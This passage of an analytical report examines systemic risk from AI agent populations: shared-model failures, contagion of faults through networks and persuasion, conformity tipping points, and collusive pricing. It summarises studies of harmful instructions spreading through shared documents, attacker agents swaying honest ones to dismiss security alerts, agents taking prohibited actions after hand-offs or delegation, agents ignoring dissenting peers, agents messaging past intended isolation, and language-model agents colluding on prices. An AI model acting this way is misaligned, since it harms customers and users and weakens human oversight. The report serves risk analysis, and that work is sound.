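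The agents in the misinformation experiment shared both a model and a source of news. Each simulated market contained models from only one family, so the results do not show whether a mixture would have coped better. The framework that Ross and colleagues use suggests that a mixture would help only partly, because using different models removes the correlation from shared training but not the correlation from reading the same news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), one piece of false information pushed four models from three vendors in the same direction.

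Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns people who consult a model, not agents. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared US share trading during 21 ChatGPT outages with trading at the same times on the five preceding trading days. During the outages, small investors traded 5.6% less. The strongest common pattern in share prices explained 11.4% of their movement, down from 17.0%, and the volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%, more than twice the fall in volatility specific to single companies. This is what we would expect if ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas without their talking to one another. The link is indirect, because the study had no data on who was using ChatGPT or what they asked. University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study in which small investors' trading also became more aligned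 after ChatGPT's release, but short-term volatility became more stable.

### Is one good model safer than many poor ones?

It can be. Suppose the choice is between one good model that fails on 1% of days and ten poor ones, each used by a tenth of the agents and each failing independently on 5% of days. As before, a failure costs each affected agent $100, and the agents' own errors cost $1 a day.

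| | One good model | Ten poor models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per agent | $2 | $6 |
| Expected shortfall at the 95% level | $21 | $23.50 |
| More than half the agents fail together | Every 100 days | About once in 1,000 years |

The good model is better on both financial measures. The poor models are better only if something, such as a payment system or the human staff who take over, breaks down when a majority of the agents fail at once. As with the wholesaler, the choice depends on whether damage grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures. If it grows much faster, a population may be safer with models that are individually worse.

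Much of the scholarly debate concerns hiring, where the damage is closer to proportionate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers rely on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out of every job.

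Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would leave out only about 0.3%. But accurate models should agree about who is unqualified, so part of that gap comes from agreement that employers want. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since about as many people find jobs as they would without it, and those with offers have more choice among employers.

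These arguments apply poorly to payments, trading or computer security, where a hundred simultaneous failures can do far more than a hundred times the damage of one. But they do show that the number of models is not all that matters. Replacing an excellent shared model with several careless ones could raise everyday losses a great deal, and the comparison above favored the careless models by assuming that they fail completely independently.

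### Does changing vendor add diversity?

Buying from several vendors may not prevent a monoculture, because different vendors' models can make mistakes for the same reasons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives three such reasons: vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models or train new models on the outputs of old ones, and test their products against the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Using both models as a precaution would have given a buyer almost no benefit.

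Vendors do make some difference, though. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, by about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on the other. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider, but they had only 21 pairs and could easily have missed an effect that small. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) asked six leading models to predict stock returns from news headlines and found substantial differences between providers, which they attribute to differences in how the models reason about causes.

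Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined three or five programs by majority vote. The vote could correct a program's mistake on a test only if most of the group passed that test. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% for groups of programs from a single model. Mixing models therefore recovered some of the benefit lost to shared failures, but failures became more alike on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where an independent check would be most useful. Rewording the request for a program made almost no difference.

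In the same study, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, whereas Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues report that stronger models are more alike. The studies used different tasks and measures (failing the same test, choosing the same wrong answer, or placing a similar order), so correlation may rise with ability in some kinds of work and fall in others. Even where stronger models agree more often when they are wrong, they are wrong less often, so they can still share fewer errors in total.

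Measured differences between models are a better guide than brand names to whether the models will fail together. Tieman and Markou assembled groups of five models whose writing had the least structure in common. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. The gain is useful because the test requires only the models' outputs, but the models' errors are still far from independent, and Tieman and Markou have not tried the test on agents that use tools.

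Even when a population of agents runs on several models, most of its activity can come from one. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran simulated markets with five agents on each of three small models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When they replaced a factual announcement of layoffs with one that also explained them, Mistral agents went from trading at 14% of their opportunities to trading at 75%, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Mistral agents were a third of the population throughout, so a register of which models firms have installed would not have shown the change. In a later test with six other corporate events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the same facts also changed which models traded, though the models that gained were not always the same.

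### One product defect and a system-wide exposure

A shared flaw is a defect in one product and also a risk to the whole system, and the expected-shortfall formula has a term for each. The probability p depends mainly on the product, since a developer can lower it by testing updates before release. The size M, averaged over the whole population, depends on how many agents use the model and how much money or authority they have.

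Because the formula multiplies M by p, halving the chance of a shock reduces the expected shortfall exactly as much as halving the share of agents it hits. In the $100 example, a developer who makes bad updates ten times rarer reduces the expected shortfall from $21 to $3, but a bad update that gets through still costs every agent $100. The total loss on that day shrinks only if fewer agents depend on the model or if they can do less before someone stops them. A product regulator and a system-wide supervisor could therefore each have good reason to act on the same flaw, whichever of them is responsible for it.

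The boundary is harder to draw when the model has no defect. A model that leans slightly towards buying shares might suit any one investor, and a tester could reasonably pass it, but a million trading agents that share that leaning can move prices. Ross and colleagues argue that a model could excel on every standard evaluation and still add to this kind of risk, and they propose auditing the correlation between models as well as each model's quality. They also point out that each firm has an incentive to choose the most capable model, even if all firms would be safer using a greater variety of models. A firm that switches to a weaker model suffers all the harm from its extra mistakes, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

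## How does a fault in one agent spread to others?

Agents that run on different models can still fail together if one of them passes its fault to the rest through a shared file, a tool or a message. Whether the fault dies out or sweeps through the population depends mainly on the *branching ratio*, which is the average number of further agents that each faulty agent affects while most of the population is still unaffected. If an agent has c links to other agents on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability q, the ratio is

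β = c × q.

Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases and call it the reproduction number.

### The threshold at 1

Suppose each agent has 10 links and a fault crosses 8% of them. The first faulty agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, and so on. The average total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, whether the population has a thousand members or a million. If each faulty agent instead affects more than one other on average, the fault tends to reach more agents in each generation until it runs short of unaffected ones, unless it dies out early by chance.

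Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result from network theory to find how far it gets. Suppose that links join agents at random and that a large outbreak eventually affects a share S of them. The average agent then has βS links that would bring it the fault from an affected agent. In a large random network, the chance that an agent has no such link is exp(−βS), and the agents without one are the share 1 − S that escapes. Therefore

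S = 1 − exp(−βS).

Zero always solves this equation, and a positive solution exists only if β is above 1.

| Links per agent | Chance of transmission | Branching ratio | Share affected in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.8 | No large outbreak; about 5 agents on average |
| 10 | 12% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 80% |

S is also the chance that a fault in a randomly chosen agent starts a large outbreak. At a ratio of 1.2, about 31% of faults reach about 31% of the population, and the rest die out. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations of 4,000 abstract agents match the equation to within about half a percentage point. This supports the algebra but doesn't show that real agents behave this way.

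### Persuasion as a second channel

Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion through ordinary messages as a second channel, with its own ratio, alongside technical links such as shared passwords and tools. If each agent can message c′ others, and each recipient complies with probability p, the combined ratio is

β = cq + c′p.

In the example, the technical links have a ratio of 0.8 and the messages 0.4. A security team that examined only the technical links would expect a fault to die out after reaching about five agents. But the combined ratio is 1.2, so a large outbreak would reach 31% of the population, even though neither channel could sustain one alone.

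The sum is correct only if a persuaded agent then spreads the fault through both channels. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the threshold depends on the larger of the two ratios, and the same fault would die out after about eight agents on average. Nagaraj and Lee think the sum is usually more accurate where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read. They also recommend the sum to supervisors because it is more cautious.

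The second channel also weakens the common defence of dividing the technical network into isolated segments. With m equal segments, a fault that starts in one of them can reach at most S/m of the population. At a ratio of 2, for example, 16 segments cut the largest outbreak from 80% to 5%. An attacker who can start a fault in every segment at once can still reach 80%. An ordinary fault may also reach 80% if messages still cross the boundaries. If the messages alone have a ratio of 1.2, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of the population, however many segments the technical network has.

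Even a message ratio of 0.4 can be enough to spread a fault between segments. Suppose engineers rearrange the technical links so that each agent keeps the same number, but all within its own segment. The combined ratio is still 1.2, and messages carry the fault from one segment to the next. Segments help only if they reduce the number of links or also restrict messages.

Using a variety of models may not help much against persuasion either. A technical attack on one model often fails on another, so variety lowers q. But Nagaraj and Lee suspect that a persuasive message would work on many models because it is written to suit a task, though they have not tested this. Other controls, such as labels that let an agent tell its owner's instructions from a peer's text, would lower p.

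### What a random network leaves out

In a random network, most agents have a similar number of links. Real networks often have hubs, which make the average number of links misleading. Suppose that 90% of agents have 5 links and 10% have 55, so the average is still 10. A fault that travels along a link arrives at a hub 55% of the time, because hubs have 55% of all the link ends. It can then spread along 54 other links, compared with 4 from an ordinary agent. The average over the agents it reaches is 31.5 onward links. With a transmission chance of 8%, the branching ratio is about 2.5, not the 0.8 implied by an average of 10 links.

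In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how much hubs, the agents with many links, matter when a few stubborn agents try to overturn a convention. Agents met in pairs and tried to pick the same word from two options, remembering only their last five meetings. To simulate 10,000 agents, the researchers used recorded choice probabilities from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share of stubborn agents needed to convert the rest was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links. The game is simple, and unlike in an infection, an agent may need several contacts before it changes its choice. But the results show that an attacker's choice of starting point matters, which a model that treats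 all agents alike cannot show.

A single average can also hide links between groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two kinds of agent. A faulty agent of the first kind affects 0.75 others of its own kind and 0.40 of the second. A faulty agent of the second kind affects 0.45 others of its own kind and 0.55 of the first. Two supervisors who each checked only one kind would find ratios of 0.75 and 0.45 and call both groups safe. The ratio for the whole population, which includes faults that pass between the two kinds, is 1.09.

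*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes recovery in its ratio by counting only the contacts that a faulty agent makes before it corrects itself or someone stops it. Halving the time that faulty agents stay active therefore lowers the ratio as much as halving their contacts per hour.

### Spread among language-model agents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how harmful instructions spread among personal assistants that could not message one another. Each assistant worked for a different simulated user and had its own memory, and the users exchanged documents. The researchers ran three settings with 30 assistants each, once with each of four models. At the start, three documents contained a harmful instruction, and all other documents and memories were clean.

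Early in the runs, each infected assistant infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The instruction eventually reached 60–80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% of those on Kimi K2.6, and 90–100% of those on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For averages in that range, the random-network equation gives a final reach of only 42–82%. Part of the difference probably comes from starting with three infected documents in such a small population.

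Transmission was uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of transmissions. One document caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read an infected document again.

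In smaller tests with 3 to 12 assistants, limited exposure to infected documents held back the spread more than resistance to them did. A clean assistant that read an infected document adopted the instruction 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model, so these figures show what a determined attacker could achieve, not how quickly an accidental error would spread. Every assistant in a run also used the same model, so the tests do not show how much a mixture of models would slow the spread.

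In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied how agents influence each other through repeated pressure. Most of their populations had 12 agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small older model. The agents met in pairs, and each decided whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. Their instructions rewarded them for matching their partners, and each agent remembered its last five meetings.

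When tested alone as a baseline, an agent had a 39% chance of dismissing one borderline alert and a 34% chance of dismissing another. In populations with no attackers, conformity alone widened the gap between the two alerts from 4 to 28 percentage points and reversed it, so that agents became more likely to dismiss the second alert than the first.

The researchers then replaced some agents with attackers that always voted to dismiss and argued for it. Three attackers among 12 agents raised the honest agents' dismissal rate on one alert by 21 percentage points. When honest agents could see one another's reasons, the rate fell by 2 points instead. Showing reasons was an unreliable defence, however, because on the other alert it reduced the attackers' effect but made agents readier to dismiss even without an attack. On average, those populations reached sustained dismissal, by at least three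 quarters of the honest agents, sooner than populations whose reasons were hidden.

On this second alert, records of normal operation predicted the response to an attack better than tests of isolated agents did. Magistrali and Shani used such records to forecast average dismissal rates in a population of 12 agents. They forecast 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0% with two, four and five attackers, and the measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. Forecasts for populations of 24 and 48 agents tended to be too high but met the target of falling within five percentage points of the measured rates. The target was lenient for the three 12-agent forecasts, since guessing 65% each time would also have met it.

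After the researchers replaced six attackers with honest agents, the average dismissal rate returned nearly to its original level, even when the attack had lasted 30 rounds. The honest agents had yielded to the attackers' pressure but did not keep it going themselves. In the fitted model, a 10-point rise in the honest agents' dismissal rate leads to a further rise of at most about 9 points, so the shift fades once the attackers are gone. However, the uncertainty range for that figure includes values above 10, for which the shift is no longer guaranteed to fade. The experiment also used only one AI model and told agents to conform, so it cannot show how common such influence is in practice.

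### The first fault and the size of the outbreak

The first fault is a microprudential matter because it occurs in one agent, the agent's deployer can test for it, and repairing it early prevents the outbreak. The size of the outbreak is a macroprudential matter because it depends on how many agents are linked and how readily they pass faults on. Darius and colleagues' definition of emergent behaviour includes the outbreak but not the first fault.

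No single deployer controls the branching ratio, and each new link might look harmless to the two firms that create it. Suppose that a fault crosses 8% of links and that deployers gradually connect their agents to more partners. With 10 links per agent, the ratio is 0.8 and the average fault affects 5 agents. With 12, the ratio is 0.96 and the average fault affects 25. With 13, the ratio is 1.04 and a large outbreak can reach about 8% of the population, whatever its size.

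One careful firm can do little to reverse this. Suppose the ratio is 2 and a firm with 5% of the agents, spread evenly through the network, makes all of them immune. A large outbreak would still reach 77% of the other agents, down from 80%. Half the population would have to be immune to bring the ratio down to 1. The firm's incentive to act is also weak, because even at a ratio of 0.8 the average fault affects five agents, and four of them may belong to someone else. In a separate model of cyberattacks, Nagaraj and Lee find that firms linked by contagion spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with how far a fault can travel.

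A deployer may not know which agents are linked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during one period quickly joined in a harmful activity. One company ran all of these agents, so it could at least investigate the whole network.

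### Would sound agents resist infection?

If every agent were good at rejecting faults from its peers, q and p would be low and outbreaks would die out without a system-wide supervisor. This can work well near the threshold. When the ratio is 1.6, halving the chance of transmission turns a possible outbreak across 64% of the population into one that affects five agents on average. Better resistance also makes attacks more expensive. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for an instruction that would spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants took 4,002 trial jobs. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 because of the cost, though they do not regard it as immune.

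Good behaviour on ordinary work is poor evidence that an agent will resist a fault passed on by another. Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 tasks and found that they took a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When a model instead took over a job that another agent had left just before a prohibited action, it carried out that action in 40–95% of cases. Each model also did so more often than when asked for the action directly. The study tested only single hand-offs with constructed histories, and each model tried each task once. Still, if every agent that took the prohibited action also passed the job on, three hand-offs per agent would be enough to cross the threshold even at the lowest rate, since each faulty agent would lead to an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 more.

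The resistance that agents need also depends on how many others they can reach. To keep the ratio below 1, the chance of transmission must be below 1/c, where c is the number of links per agent. That limit is 10% with 10 links but 0.1% with 1,000. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that a tenfold increase in links cancels out a tenfold fall in transmission. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in that analysis crosses the threshold once there are more than ten agents. A developer can reduce the chance of transmission, but the operators of forums and shared workspaces largely determine how many links each agent has.

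A faulty agent can spread harm without infecting other agents. If it posts a false report about a company, sound agents that trust the report may sell the company's shares, and other agents may then sell because the price has fallen. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calls this propagation without compromise. Testing the sellers for infection would find nothing, because only the agent that posted the report is faulty.

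## Can agents that each work as intended cause harm together?

In the wholesaler example, 40 shops got no crates although no agent was faulty. If real AI agents can cause harm this way, that would be the strongest argument for a system-wide supervisor. To prove that they can, an experiment has to show both that each agent was sound alone and that the group did harm, and few experiments do.

### Groups that develop a bias

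In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game much like the word-matching game that Passaro and colleagues used to study hubs. Agents again met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings. They gained 100 points if they picked the same name from a list and lost 50 if they didn't, and they did not know that they belonged to a group. Each group ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. With all four models, groups came to share one name without being instructed to reach a general agreement.

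The single-agent baseline was an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory. When the only names were Q and M, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. Yet groups of each model settled on one name more often than the other, and Llama 3.1 groups favoured M.

The bias came from how agents responded to their memories. When a Llama 3.1 agent played M while its partner played Q, then switched to Q while its next partner played M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With M and Q swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The agent was therefore neutral only until it had some experience. By the third meeting, agents chose M about 56% of the time on average, and each successful match on M made them more likely to choose it again.

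*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the game to 11 pairs of socially sensitive words and four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The study ran each pair 1,000 times with 24 agents and compared the results with an agent's first choice. Some groups amplified the first-choice preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference where there had been none.

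They then changed only the size of the group. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". GPT-4o had no first-choice preference between "White" and "African", but the share of its groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

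Neither study demonstrates harm, because it didn't matter which word the agents settled on. But they show that an agent's first choice poorly predicts what a group of its copies will do.

### How a pull towards the majority creates a tipping point

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 model, on 100 pairs of opinions about topics ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

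For almost all the models and pairs, the chance that an agent chose opinion A fitted one formula:

P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is A's lead, the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

If β is 1.5 and h is 0.05, then near an even split, each extra percentage point of support for A raises an agent's chance of choosing A by about 1.5 points.

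| Share of the group that supports A | Chance that an agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 93% |

At 50% support, agents choose A 54% of the time, so A gains supporters, and its larger share attracts still more. The growth stops at about 94%, where as many agents leave A as join it. At 40% support, agents choose A only 39% of the time, so A loses supporters until it reaches about 9%. The tipping point between these two stable outcomes is 42%. A large group that starts with 45% support for A ends up almost unanimous for A, while one that starts with 40% ends up almost unanimous for B, even though every agent slightly prefers A.

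Two outcomes are possible only if conformity is strong enough. If β is 1 or less, each extra percentage point of support for A raises an agent's chance of choosing A by at most one point, so an initial lead fades. With a β of 0.8 and the same leaning, the group settles at 59% for A wherever it starts. A strong enough leaning toward A can also keep the group from getting stuck on B. With a β of 1.5, the group can get stuck there only if agents choose A less than about 60% of the time when the others are evenly split.

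The formula also explains how a temporary attack can do lasting damage. Suppose 100 agents have settled at 94% for A, and an attacker adds 15 that always support B. Support for A among the original agents collapses and stays near 9% after the attacker withdraws. Adding only seven agents that always support A would reverse the change, because the group's own leaning toward A would help them.

The experiments followed this pattern. Groups of agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of agents started with "biological sex classification", almost all groups stayed with it. Adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones switched a group permanently. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always returned to renewable energy, even after an attack by 225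 stubborn agents. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that two stable outcomes are possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

However, the researchers call a group misaligned when it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen if its opinions had started evenly split, so a group that prefers cats can become misaligned by choosing dogs. They also estimated each model's leaning from replies it gave while it could see other agents' opinions, so their main results don't compare the groups with isolated agents.

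Not all groups have two stable outcomes, either. The security-alert populations that Magistrali and Shani studied recovered once the attackers were gone, and appeared to have only one stable outcome. A supervisor would therefore have to measure conformity for each model, task and way of showing agents what their peers think.

### Teams that divide up a task

Harm is easier to recognise when agents produce something that people would use. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents gave business advice in situations where US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law, such as a bank trying to increase its lending profits. In the other two, they wrote software, one program to recommend news and one to decide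 which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The teams that gave business advice had 3 to 16 agents, with roles such as research director and cost analyst.

Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' consultancy proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received the top score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

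The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program but approved the strategy anyway.

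A better model removed much of the ethics gap, but not all of it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed a gap in only some scenarios.

The results for Opus 4.1 are good evidence that a team can behave worse than one of its members would on the same task. They are weaker evidence that a system-wide supervisor is needed, because one company would normally assemble and run such a team and could test it as a whole before using it.

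In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 harmful requests to six models. Each model acted first as a single agent and then as the smallest possible team, a pair in which a principal agent could delegate the work to a subordinate running on the same model.

| Model | Alone: complied fully | In a pair: subordinate carried out its instruction fully | In a pair: principal passed on harmful intent |
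|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% | 6% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that delegation greatly increases harm in most of the models. But principals often removed the harmful part of a request, and the third column still counts cases where a subordinate carried out the rewritten version. If only instructions with harmful intent count, delegation increased harm for DeepSeek and Qwen and reduced it for the other four models. The true effect is probably between these two results, because some rewritten instructions were still dangerous. When subordinates had tools, GPT-5 used them maliciously on 35% of the tasks, but the single agents had no tools, so that figure has no baseline.

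Some of the increase may also come from the pressure that principals worked under, such as a deadline, which the paper describes only for the pairs. The models had complied fully with between 14% and 31% of the requests when alone, so even where delegation made matters worse, the single-agent test had already found the failing.

Tracing who was accountable for each decision had mixed results as a remedy. It cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65% to 6% but raised full execution by GPT-5's subordinates from 37% to 53%.

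### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing is a clearer case of agents doing what their owners want and harming other people. Suppose two shops each earn $400 a day when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $700 on the first day, but the rival retaliates and both earn $100 a day for the next week. Undercutting brings in $1,400 over the eight days, while keeping the price high brings in $3,200. Two programs that each learn this will keep prices high without communicating, and customers will pay more.

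*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices high without being instructed to cooperate. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and could communicate only through those prices. They used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned the most. After learning, they typically made 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over ordinary competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

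Testing one program alone would probably not reveal the high prices, because they depend on how the programs react to each other. Against a rival that always charges a low price, a program gains nothing by keeping its own price high, so it would look competitive.

Some economists doubt that the programs learn to punish each other. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices can result from too little experimentation, when programs settle on a price before discovering that cutting it would raise profits. If so, each program is individually flawed, and better learning might lower prices. Q-learning programs also need a very large number of rounds to learn, which few real markets would allow.

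Language models remove that practical obstacle because they arrive already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. GPT-4 could also find the most profitable price when it was the only seller, so the high prices did not come from an inability to set prices well. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly changed how high prices went, so a developer has some control over the outcome.

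Pierucci and colleagues cite another experiment in which language-model agents learned to divide markets between them without being told to collude. They also cite evidence that telling agents not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, while rules that an outside system enforces can reduce collusion. Conversations between agents can lead an investigator to suspect collusion that didn't happen, since some agents discuss colluding but don't do it.

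*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. The study had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. Still, this pattern is what interaction harm would produce, because a defect in the software itself should also have raised margins when only one station used it.

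### Were the agents sound to begin with?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several group experiments, including those by De Marzo et al. and Shen et al. He thinks they show that agents that look safe can form a group that behaves badly. But he notes that the studies define alignment differently and that none of them proves the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

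A sceptic can generalise this and argue that group harm always reveals something about individual agents that a better test would have caught. On this view, an agent in a group responds only to what it sees, so it would respond the same way if a tester showed it the same messages outside the group.

The group experiments partly support this objection. Eight short invented histories are enough to reveal the bias of the supposedly neutral agent in the naming game. Flint and colleagues simulated large groups without running a model for every choice. They recorded how one agent responded to each of the 1,365 memories possible with two words and five remembered meetings, then calculated what a group of such agents would do. Magistrali and Shani found that tests of a single agent overestimated dismissals of a borderline alert by 18 percentage points. But when an explicit rule prohibited dismissal,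 the same kind of test closely predicted the group's behaviour, even when six attackers kept voting to dismiss.

Sometimes what looks like a group effect comes almost entirely from the underlying model. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, had agents discuss how far they agreed with various claims. On whether the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents finished about 46 points, on a 100-point scale, below the average belief that the researchers had given them at the start. The agents had returned to the model's default view rather than persuading one another.

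The usual reply is that "sound" can only mean that an agent passes tests somebody can run. With ten names instead of two, the number of possible memories in the naming game rises from 1,365 to more than ten billion, and real agents read free text. Großmann cites proofs that no finite set of observations can generally certify an agent's behaviour across unlimited situations, though these proofs concern the worst case and don't rule out useful tests for a narrower range of situations. He also argues that testers must set the standard in advance, since otherwise people can call any agent misaligned after something goes wrong. If "sound" meant that an agent could never contribute to a group harm, the claim that sound agents make a sound group would be true by definition and no use to a supervisor.

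Feasible tests can still be much better than a single question to an isolated agent if they resemble the group. Yang measured how far each of five models moved towards the opinion of one other agent. DeepSeek moved most and Claude least. But in written discussions among six agents, Claude's groups converged and DeepSeek's stayed far apart, the reverse of their order in the one-on-one test. Showing one agent the written arguments of a whole group worked better, and across 16 models the results predicted fairly well which groups would converge.

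A stronger version of the reply holds even if testing is perfect, because complete knowledge of one agent would not reveal how many others behave like it. In the numerical example, a group of agents with a β of 1.5 could get stuck on B. If 40% of them instead decided without looking at their peers, the group would settle at about 68% for A wherever it started. The remaining conformists would be unchanged, so a tester who examined one of them could not tell whether its conformity was dangerous.

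By this standard, the naming game's agents were not individually unbiased, because a simple test reveals their bias. The effect of group size does meet the standard, since the agents were identical in small and large groups. So does the tipping point, for the models and questions that produce it. Neither finding yet involves real damage. The teams running on Opus 4.1 did produce worse work than the same model alone, but their owner could have discovered this by testing the team. *Delegated Misalignment* offers little evidence that agents working as intended cause harm together, because its agents often failed alone.

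Pricing comes closest to the strict case. Each program serves its owner, customers bear the loss, and no seller can detect the problem by checking its own program for faults. It remains uncertain how often high prices come from programs that have learned to retaliate and how often they come from programs that stopped experimenting too soon.

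## Do AI agents amplify booms, runs and crashes?

The five banks that sold bonds made a fall in prices worse because they all responded to the same pressure at the same time. A population of AI agents could be procyclical in the same way if its members react to one another's latest moves. The damage depends on how strongly they react and whether they react more strongly when conditions are bad.

### The multiplier

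Nagaraj and Lee model these reactions by adding two amounts. Each agent's loss is its own loss plus a share λ of the average loss among its peers, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If the agents' own losses average μ, the average total loss A satisfies

A = μ + λA, so A = μ/(1 − λ).

Following the reactions round by round gives the same answer. If λ is 0.5, an average loss of $1 leads to a reaction of 50 cents, then a reaction to that reaction of 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. If λ is 0.9, the total is $10. Economists call 1/(1 − λ) the social multiplier.

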